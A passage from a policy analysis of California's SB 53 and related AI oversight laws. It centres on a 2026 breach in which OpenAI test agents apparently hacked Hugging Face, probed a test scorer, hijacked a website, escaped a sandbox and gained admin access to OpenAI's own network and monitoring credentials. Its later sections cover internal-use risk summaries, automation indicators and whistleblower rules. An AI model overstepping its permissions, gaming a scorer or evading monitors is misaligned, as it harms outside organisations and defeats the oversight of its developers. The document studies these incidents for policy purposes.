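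Outside researchers discovered an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) to Sam Altman describes nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. The researchers believed that OpenAI knew about this by June and had cut off the agents' access. In early September, Reuters journalists linked OpenAI to the hijacking of the site, which they dated to May.

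An OpenAI employee told Time that the Hugging Face breach looked from the outside like a big warning shot, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The letter asked OpenAI for a list of all such incidents.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the Australian government until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the technology magazine Information Age, reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

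The Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to check its own test logs. Kyla Guru, who manages policy on cyber threats at the company, told the August hearing that Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 logs and found three cases in which its models got into the systems of real organisations. Guru explained that someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake and that the models believed they were still in an exercise (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Anthropic halted the testing, notified the organisations and asked an outside group to review the incidents.

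In July, KQED warned that silence from other developers, including Meta, did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Within weeks, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems, had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions.

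Most of these disclosures came from the companies themselves, which counts in favour of voluntary openness. But many came only after the Hugging Face breach had drawn the attention of journalists and lawmakers, and the companies decided what to look for and when to publish their findings. Mission Local found that SB 53 had not covered the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the German website either.

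### An inquiry on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI let three researchers investigate the breach, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than a report under SB 53 would have given Cal OES. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. They also explained the attack differently. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how its scorer worked.

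OpenAI limited the inquiry to activity from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the sightings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or how well the company had investigated and fixed it. They could therefore explain a great deal about the agents but very little about why staff had let the test continue after the June alert.

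OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their findings, but anyone who investigates by invitation will feel some of this pressure.

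The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model that had also played a smaller part in the attack. They found that it made errors and judged the agents it was studying too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out.

OpenAI's account covers a little of what the inquiry left out. The company admits that it should have responded faster to early signals. It also says that it had not been running its monitors of agents' written reasoning on these tests, and that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. These claims fall outside the inquiry's scope, so it did not check them independently.

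Public officials may be able to go further. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, Axios reported. A subpoena doesn't depend on voluntary cooperation, so these investigations could examine what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June. Bonta could also sue OpenAI under SB 53 for failing to report, but that case would be hard to win after the state's emergency agency said no report was due.

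### Would the vetoed bill have covered the breach?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Wiener was running for Congress and had an obvious interest in being proved right, but the final text of SB 1047 largely supports his claim. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Its definition of an incident did not require deception, and included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

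However, an incident under SB 1047 also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties. OpenAI could have argued, as it could under SB 53, that a breach with little damage and no injuries did not demonstrably increase that risk. The argument would have been weaker under SB 1047, because it would have been OpenAI's only substantial defence rather than one of several.

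SB 1047 would also have required yearly audits by outside firms. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, thinks mandatory audits and a duty to take further precautions could have helped prevent incidents like this one. An auditor with full access could have asked why the hacking test continued after June 27, a question the METR and Redwood researchers had agreed not to examine. But the episode at OpenAI lasted about ten weeks from the first note to the final alert, so a yearly audit could easily have come too early or too late to stop it.

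In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The breach does little to support that objection, since the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A spokesperson for the governor responded to the new criticism by noting that Newsom had signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked for a stronger SB 53.

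### Incidents with no outside victim

The public first heard of the breach because the agents attacked a company that could detect them and was willing to disclose the attack. Many victims would have struggled to detect or analyse it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because it resembled hacking. The company switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered heard from Anthropic only after it had searched its logs.

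OpenAI might have disclosed the breach without Hugging Face's announcement. Its own monitoring raised the alert on July 19. A day before admitting its role in the breach, it also disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. But when agents took control of an internal system in early July, OpenAI repaired it, told the software's maker about the flaw and restarted its hacking tests within two days. The public learned of this only after the Hugging Face breach had led to a much larger investigation.

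Outsiders also could not see the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If they had never attacked Hugging Face and had instead used that access to alter the training of a future model, no other company would have had an intrusion to detect or announce. The state would have learned of the change only if OpenAI had noticed it and decided that the deception clause applied, or if an employee had spoken up.

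## Regular confidential reports on models used only inside the lab

One channel in SB 53 directly covers models that a company uses but has not released. A large frontier developer must regularly send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, even if no incident has occurred. In principle, the state could have learned from such a summary about the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack while only a few OpenAI staff were using it.

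### What a developer has to send

A single sentence in the law, reproduced on Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, creates the duty to send summaries. It applies only to large frontier developers, so a start-up with a frontier model and little revenue has to report incidents but not send summaries. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

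The company's staff first assess whether its own use of a model could contribute to a catastrophe as the act defines it. They might examine whether the model could evade its monitors, or whether a rogue employee could use it to plan an attack. The company then submits a summary of its findings through a secure portal. The state does not take part in the assessment, and the act does not require the company to send the assessment itself.

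The default schedule is every three months, but a company may choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling Cal OES in writing. The act does not define "reasonable" or require the agency to approve the choice. Even on a quarterly schedule, a company could use a model internally for six weeks between two summaries. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, for at least that long before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

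### How little a summary can contain

The act requires a summary of "any" assessment, so on a literal reading, a company that has assessed nothing has nothing to report. The main protection against this is the safety framework that every large frontier developer must publish and follow, which has to cover risks from internal use. A company that never assessed those risks would probably be breaking its own framework, and the Attorney General could sue. But the company writes the framework, so it largely decides how often and how thoroughly to assess its models.

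The act also sets no minimum standard for an assessment. It does not specify which dangers to test for, how long to spend, or whether to test the "helpful-only" version that researchers use as well as the version trained to refuse. Either a short memo based on staff impressions or a three-month study with outside testers could count. Maheshwari and colleagues offer a fuller, voluntary standard in their guide, designed so that one report can meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. They want a developer to write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue that using the model is safe.

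Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that has to report only what its assessments find, with no minimum requirements for those assessments, has a reason to skip them or make them less rigorous. A lab that spends months looking for sabotage may have to send the state a worrying summary, while a competitor that spends an afternoon can honestly send a reassuring one. SB 53's penalty for misleading statements does not solve this, because it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Arnold and Llerena recommend setting minimum requirements, and suggest that companies could anonymise and combine their reports so that no company is worse off for uncovering a problem.

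A summary of even a careful assessment leaves out useful information. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded in a risk report that catastrophic risk from automating AI research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used its Opus 4.6 model. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample, more detailed answer options and other kinds of evidence, including some that would give earlier warning. On the original evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Later evidence indicated that the model could not do research in some key areas, so the conclusion may well have been right, but Anthropic had not yet shown it. An official told only that the risk was very low could not have discovered any of this.

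SB 53's largest omission is that it does not require a developer to report how much of its research is done by AI. A company could truthfully tell Cal OES that internal use of its models poses little catastrophic risk, without mentioning that AI agents now design and run most of its experiments. A careful assessor might still include that fact, because agents with so much responsibility have more opportunities to evade control.

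### Reporting on a schedule or at release

Despite these weaknesses, reporting on a regular schedule has advantages over the more familiar practice of publishing a safety report with each new model. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR has argued that periodic reports save time and remove an incentive to rush assessments before a launch. When a report is tied to a release, a tester who finds something troubling two days before the launch cannot investigate it properly without delaying the product. A quarterly report puts less pressure on the tester because the company can release its product whether or not the report is ready.

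Reports tied to release also don't cover models that a company keeps to itself, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

A periodic report can also cover the whole company. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to work with AI companies on periodic assessments of the risk of losing control of their systems, and to use these to judge whether the whole industry posed a significant near-term danger. The wider scope matters because a model's danger depends on its permissions, its monitors and the other systems it works with. Before the Hugging Face attack, testing one OpenAI agent alone might have revealed little about what hundreds could do together.

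A company that reports on a regular schedule can start using a dangerous model the day after it files a report. A law could therefore also require an extra report whenever a company starts using a much more capable model. SB 53 mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but lets the company decide when an update is appropriate.

### What happens after a summary arrives

Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, but the act's reporting section, as Counsel Stack publishes it, doesn't require the agency to review internal-use summaries. The section does require it to restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know" and to protect the summaries from anyone else.

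The public is unlikely to learn anything from these summaries. Like incident reports, they are exempt from California's public-records law. The yearly report that Cal OES must produce from January 2027 covers only critical safety incidents, so it does not have to mention the summaries or how many arrived. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given lab has sent four detailed summaries this year or none.

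State legislators have little more access to the internal-use summaries. The provision that lets Cal OES share incident reports with them and with other authorities does not mention these summaries. On a cautious reading, the agency may not share them, though its lawyers could argue that a federal expert has a specific need to know. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan complained in August that compliance with SB 53 was unclear, but the act gave the legislature no clear right to see the summaries to check compliance.

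Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, had predicted something similar in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. In September 2026, more than eight months after the act took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to US Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do".

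Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict sharing this information in particular. Assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of findings that matter for national security, and Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on those, as it did with Mythos. A summary might describe a surprising advance in AI research, or deception that never became a reportable incident. They write that such information is "considerably less useful if locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They also note that the EU's AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries under a suitable agreement. The US government might therefore receive a finding about an American lab from European authorities that California officials did not feel free to pass on.

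#### Who can understand a summary

Cal OES should be able to keep up with the summaries. If five to eight companies each send one every three months, the agency will receive 20 to 32 a year, and one well-qualified person could study them all. Understanding the summaries will be harder. The reporting portal is on the web pages of the agency's Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose staff are better placed to assess a theft of model weights than a claim that a model could not sabotage its successor's training.

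The agency has hired at least one person with relevant knowledge, Michael Chen, who joined after he helped write the Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues. But another of the report's writers now works at Anthropic and one of the report's advisers works at OpenAI, and few state agencies can match what those companies pay.

One proposed federal budget suggests what more thorough oversight might cost. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. California would not need its own version of CAISI if it could send difficult summaries there, which is another reason to settle whether the state may share them.

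#### The case for secrecy

Confidentiality makes sense because the summaries would attract thieves and spies for the same reasons incident reports would, and a hostile government could learn from them how far ahead an American lab was. Maheshwari and colleagues intend their measures of insider threat mainly for regulators, presumably because a dishonest employee could use them to avoid detection.

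Publicity might also make the reports less informative to Cal OES than confidential ones would be, because lawyers who expect to see a summary in the news will remove anything alarming. And a lab that reads about a competitor's breakthrough in automated research may rush to catch up.

These arguments justify hiding a summary's contents from the public, but not hiding whether a company sent one, because a list of companies and filing dates would tell a thief almost nothing. They also give little reason to withhold a summary from a federal expert with a security clearance, who may be better able than Cal OES to judge whether it is credible. Federal agencies also have more experience guarding secrets than Cal OES does.

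### What authorities can demand for themselves

Under SB 53, Cal OES can receive a summary but cannot demand the assessment it summarizes. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments need investigative powers because they often do not know which details matter until after a serious event. Other authorities already have such powers under older laws.

In mid-October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation, which had begun that summer, reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs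 testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

A subpoena can uncover much more than a summary, because investigators can read what engineers wrote to each other at the time and question executives about it under oath instead of relying on the company's own account. But they have to know enough to ask, and they can obtain only what exists. If a lab never tested whether its model would sabotage research, investigators will learn that there was no test, but not what it would have found.

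The FTC's legal authority also doesn't fit unreleased models well. The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which is less suited to a model with no customers than to a company that misleads its customers about safeguards. If a company has said nothing in public about its best internal system, it has made no promise about that system that it could break. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports on a measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The agency would then have a specific duty to enforce and would depend less on finding a deceived consumer.

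### What a report on research-led progress would contain

Labs currently choose what to disclose about how AI is changing their own research. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the model had helped to build itself and that many OpenAI researchers described their job as "fundamentally different from what it was just two months ago" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*). OpenAI gave no figure with this statement that anyone could compare with the next quarter's.

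The companies have since published more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported measures of its staff's productivity, AI's role in development, and people's ability to oversee and interrupt AI agents. OpenAI has reported how fast it runs experiments and how often people have to step in on tasks of different lengths. Both companies can stop publishing these figures or change how they calculate them.

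#### A quarterly filing

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) covers a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the federal government a closer view of AI's role in developing new models. The group had described such a system in August. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) adapts the rules for publicly traded companies, which file accounts every quarter and must promptly announce major events in between. A frontier developer would file a confidential report every quarter on the automation of its research, and would also file within four business days of discovering a material change.

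The proposal covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because it counts spending instead of revenue, it would include a well-funded start-up with little revenue, which SB 53 exempts from submitting summaries.

Each filing would give the share of computing power that the company devotes to autonomous AI work in each category of research. The company could add estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI replaced, but only as a supplement, because estimates are harder to audit. The company would also report what share of the AI's output people had examined, and whether their review met a fixed test of meaningful oversight. Under that test, people must be able to intervene before the AI's work enters the wider research process, and the work must arrive slowly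 enough for them to check each piece properly.

The company would have to keep the underlying records, which the government or an accredited outsider it sends could examine. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not just for disclosing something truthfully. This removes part of the incentive to avoid looking for problems, although an alarming filing could still lead to an examination and stricter reporting. The public would receive summaries of only the safety, testing and oversight material, along with periodic reports that combine data from all the companies.

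#### Choosing the indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and singles out four as promising for confidential reports to governments. These four are the first four rows of the table below. The fifth row compares internal with public models, a comparison that neither the four measures nor the quarterly filing covers directly.

| What the lab would report | What an increase could mean | How it could mislead |
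|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power that AI agents use for research | AI is doing more of the research | Agents can use a lot of computing power and achieve little |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Machines are replacing researchers | The share also rises when chips become more expensive |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as which research to pursue | People are handing over control | The figures depend on what staff say in surveys |
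| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | The lab needs more oversight | Better monitoring also finds more attempts |
| Lead of the best internal model over the best public one on the same tests | Outsiders' knowledge is going out of date | Both models may get nearly full marks on easy tests |

No single row is reliable, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several together. If AI takes part in more major decisions while people find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone. They also suggest that governments could collect industry-wide totals to protect commercial secrets. Totals would track a broad trend well, but they could hide one lab pulling far ahead of the others, which is the case that matters most if progress is research-led.

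The share of code that AI writes, which companies often quote, is a poor substitute for these measures. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a research team's time and AI makes 90 percent of the coding instantaneous. The team still has 64 percent of its original work to do, so its research goes about 1.6 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.64). To tell whether research is accelerating, a regulator would also need to know how long the rest of the work takes.

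Regular filings could even help settle the dispute over whether automated research feeds on itself. Eth and Davidson's test for acceleration compares growth in software efficiency with growth in total research effort. Another of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose tracks this efficiency, as the reduction in computing power needed to reach a given test score. A regulator with both figures could calculate the ratio

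r = log(growth in software efficiency) ÷ log(growth in total research effort)

and check whether it was above 1. If total effort doubled and software became 2.5 times as efficient, r would be about 1.3 and progress should speed up. If software became only 1.6 times as efficient, r would be about 0.7 and progress should slow down.

Real data would be messier, because somebody has to decide how many human hours an AI agent's work is worth, and a lab that buys more chips can run more experiments, which would make its researchers look more productive than they are. Erdil and Barnett's objection that experiments hold back the loop is about this. Even so, several quarters of figures from several labs would be much better evidence than either side has now. The August blueprint gives this as one of its reasons for compulsory disclosure, because companies now hold the evidence on whether the loop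 runs away or stalls, and they have reasons to keep it private. These filings are a good hedge because a government would benefit from knowing either answer.

#### Whether anyone could act on the figures

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that most such measures lag behind the automation they track, and that nobody has established what value would indicate too much risk. An official who learns that AI agents use 60 percent of a lab's research computing power cannot tell from that figure alone whether to intervene. Even the rate at which people step in to correct AI agents, which the paper describes as the closest available measure of oversight, is flawed, because a researcher who understands the AI's code may step in as often as one who keeps asking for changes until it runs.

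A lab already knows what it spends on chips and salaries, so it could report the ratio of the two next quarter. Other measures are harder, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to define what counts as an attempt at subversion and build systems to detect it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and counts measures of recursive self-improvement among the tools that do not yet exist, which is fair for the harder measures but too pessimistic about the basic figures. A law could start with spending and computing power and add the harder measures as the methods improve.

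If each company decides for itself which changes are material, the four-day filing will have the same problem as SB 53's deception clause. The blueprint leaves such details to a regulator, which could set a numerical threshold in advance. For example, it might require a filing whenever the share of computing power used by autonomous agents rises by ten percentage points within a quarter.

Support for collecting this information is growing. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies share their progress towards automating research, how they manage the risks, and any incidents that result. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would give federal evaluators more information about models' ability to do AI research on their own. NIST, the federal standards institute, houses CAISI,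 so the work would go to people who already test frontier models.

Singer and colleagues want California to prepare for recursive self-improvement, the point when AI fully automates AI research. They also want the state to strengthen the network of organisations that can evaluate models and to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check the results. So far, however, California's rules on internal-use summaries rely mainly on trusting the companies. Until the state can examine the evidence behind a summary, it will depend on employees to say when the summary is wrong.

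## Legal protection for employees who report a danger

Employees who tell the government that their company's safety summary is wrong risk their jobs. In most American states, the law protects them only if they report that the company broke a law, but many of the dangers in AI development involve no lawbreaking. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote, in a passage LawAI quotes, that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated".

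Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised in June that the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach could break out of their test, and had warned a government agency. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), it is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Most protections for private employees cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

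California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. But it protects them only when they report something they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal, and it leaves out contractors. New York's law is broader on both points, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger, even if the company has broken no law. These protections are in the Labor Code, separate from the act's transparency and reporting rules, and apply to every frontier developer, including those with less than $500 million in revenue.

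The act gives this protection to "covered employees", whom the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests whether models can escape control clearly qualifies, but it is uncertain who outside the safety team does. LawAI points out that the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so anyone who works on information security could argue that they address that risk. A company could answer that the definition covers only the few people who manage catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide.

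The definition also does not mention former employees, so someone who resigns in protest and speaks up a month later might have to argue that the act still applies.

#### What the employee must believe

To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and reporting. An employee whose belief was reasonable is still protected if it turns out to be wrong.

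For the first kind of report, the risk must meet the act's high minimum of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI observes that under this wording an employee who foresees 49 deaths has no protection, while New York's law covers a serious danger to even one person. Few people inside a lab could estimate the casualties from a model that escapes its controls. The employee needs only reasonable cause for the belief, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, overstated the requirement when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". But employees have to decide whether to speak before any judge has told them what counts as reasonable.

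This part of the act covers more models than the rules on incident reports do. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of "foundation models", meaning broadly trained general-purpose models, with no minimum amount of computing. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore warn about a partly trained model that has not yet reached 10^26 operations, even though the company might not have to report an incident involving it.

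The act gives much less protection to an employee who is worried about the pace of research. Suppose AI agents have doubled the speed of a lab's work and an employee thinks the government should know. The speedup alone is neither a violation of SB 53 nor a specific danger. The employee would have to connect it to one of the act's three forms of catastrophic risk, most plausibly by showing that people can no longer control what the agents do.

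#### Whom the employee may tell

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee does not have to report internally first.

The act does not define "federal authority", and both LawAI and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the US Attorney General. This second ambiguity matters less because the US Attorney General is a federal authority.

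SB 53 does not name Cal OES as a recipient for protected disclosures, although the agency receives both incident reports and internal-use summaries. Any employee may report a violation of law to Cal OES under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency. But SB 53 does not protect a safety researcher who warns Cal OES about a danger that breaks no law. The act does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public either, even when the danger is imminent.

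The state can share an employee's report to the Attorney General more freely than a company's internal-use summary. SB 53 lets the Attorney General or Cal OES send covered employees' reports to the same authorities as incident reports, including the federal government. If an evaluator and a company both describe the same dangerous model to the state, federal experts may therefore see only the evaluator's account.

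The authorities that receive the report may be unable to act on it. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. SB 53 also does not require the company to report such a danger before an incident occurs, so reporting it falls to individual employees.

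### Contracts, the internal channel and remedies

A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A second clause forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting illegal acts under section 1102.5. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through permanent workplace notices or in a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges.

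Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses of wrongdoing.

This could help when staff notice a warning sign that the people in charge do not understand, as happened before the Hugging Face breach. A quarterly report to directors might have been too slow to prevent that attack, but it would have left a record that someone raised the concern.

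Employees have reason to be wary of the internal channel. The act does not specify who should run it, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. It also does not forbid the company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report. If only a dozen people know about a test result, a manager may be able to guess. LawAI also found that an employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation only protects employees who had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who sincerely raises a poorly supported concern may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them.

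#### Proving retaliation

An employee who sues must first show that the protected report was probably a contributing factor in what the company did to them, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. Suppose a lab fires an evaluator three weeks after a report and blames missed deadlines. If the report probably played some part, the lab has to show clearly that it would have fired the evaluator anyway, not just that the deadlines were a plausible reason.

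The court can also grant a temporary order before the trial, for example to restore the employee's job. The employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the act. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force if the company appeals.

The remedies are less clear. SB 53 allows a judge to award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, but it does not list back pay, damages or permanent reinstatement. Luskin expects long disputes over what relief is available, while LawAI expects a successful employee to be entitled to damages because existing labour law also applies.

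California's labour commissioner can also fine a company that retaliates, but only up to $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 percent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The maximum fine for failing to report an incident is 100 times as high. The main deterrent is therefore a lawsuit, which the employee has to bring.

### Three people who learn of the same danger

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer in California has an unreleased model that can escape its test environment whenever it tries. Managers know this and keep using the model for research. The model has not hurt or deceived anyone, so the company has no critical safety incident to report. A safety evaluator, an engineer outside the safety team and a freelance contractor all find out.

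| | The lab has broken no law | The lab has also violated SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | SB 53 protects a report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague who can act on it | Section 1102.5 also protects a report to any other government agency, including Cal OES |
| Engineer outside the safety team | No clear protection in either statute, but perhaps a claim for wrongful discharge if fired | Section 1102.5 protects a report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague who can act on it |
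| Freelance contractor | No protection, unless a court decides that the contractor is really an employee | No protection, with the same exception |

The **evaluator** is in the best position. Assessing such risks is the evaluator's job, and the test results give reasonable cause to believe that the model could evade control. The evaluator must still be able to explain how an escape could lead to a disaster on the scale SB 53 requires. If the Attorney General does nothing and the evaluator takes the same results to a newspaper, the act does not protect that disclosure.

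The **engineer** maintains the software that schedules training runs and noticed the escapes in its logs. Unless a court reads "covered employee" broadly, the engineer needs to find a violation of law. The best place to look is the company's safety framework, which the company is legally bound to follow. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. If the framework promises a review and managers skipped it, the engineer can report a violation to Cal OES or the Attorney General. If managers held the review and decided to accept the risk, there may be no violation to report. At a smaller developer, which does not have to publish a framework, the engineer would have even less to rely on.

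If the company fires the engineer for warning about a danger that breaks no law, the engineer could still sue for wrongful discharge. California judges developed this claim for dismissals that violate public policy, and Luskin thinks it gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's high thresholds. But the courts require the policy to be based on a constitution, statute or regulation, so the engineer's lawyer would have to find a suitable law. Before speaking up, the engineer would find it hard to predict whether the lawyer could do so.

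The lab pays the **contractor** to attack its models and look for weaknesses. The contractor may know as much as the evaluator, but neither California statute covers people who are not employees. A contractor who has worked full-time for the lab for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. SB 53 bans only contracts that silence covered employees, so that ban does not help the contractor either. The contractor could use the form Cal OES provides for the public, but that form is for critical safety incidents, and this is not one.

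The same contractor would have better protection in New York, whose law protects contractors and covers reports of dangers that break no law. In September 2026, the state's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). California's Attorney General has a whistleblower hotline, but SB 53 does not guarantee anonymity or confidentiality to people who report to the state.

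### How California narrowed its protections

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An expert panel that Governor Newsom convened had also recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. In early September 2025, in the last days of the legislative session, lawmakers limited the protection to covered employees.

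The two main critics, Luskin and the *Public Press*, are right that this excluded many well-placed witnesses. Someone who runs a model's servers or trains it to write code may be the first to see its dangers. The *Public Press* compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways and found that those laws protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of hazards that are not illegal.

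However, the law is broader than both critics suggest. The list of critical safety incidents in the enacted text determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Covered employees may report, among other things, any specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, before anyone comes to harm. The *Public Press* reported that, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, employees have protection only after a safety problem has injured or killed someone, and Luskin objects that concerns should not have to result in such dramatic events before anyone can report them. Luskin's list of critical safety incidents also leaves out deception of the developer, the one kind of incident that can occur without harm.

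One late change widened the act. CalMatters' record of the drafts shows that an earlier version let employees use the internal channel to report dangers and false or misleading statements about how the company managed catastrophic risk. The final version let them report any violation of SB 53's transparency rules.

#### The sponsors' reasons

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a sponsor of the bill, gave the clearest explanation for limiting who qualifies. AI companies had pressed Senator Wiener's team about bad publicity and leaks of proprietary information. Gandhi told the *Public Press* that if too many people qualified, far more might use the protections unfairly, and that the sponsors were trying to protect the public while taking the labs' concern about trade secrets seriously.

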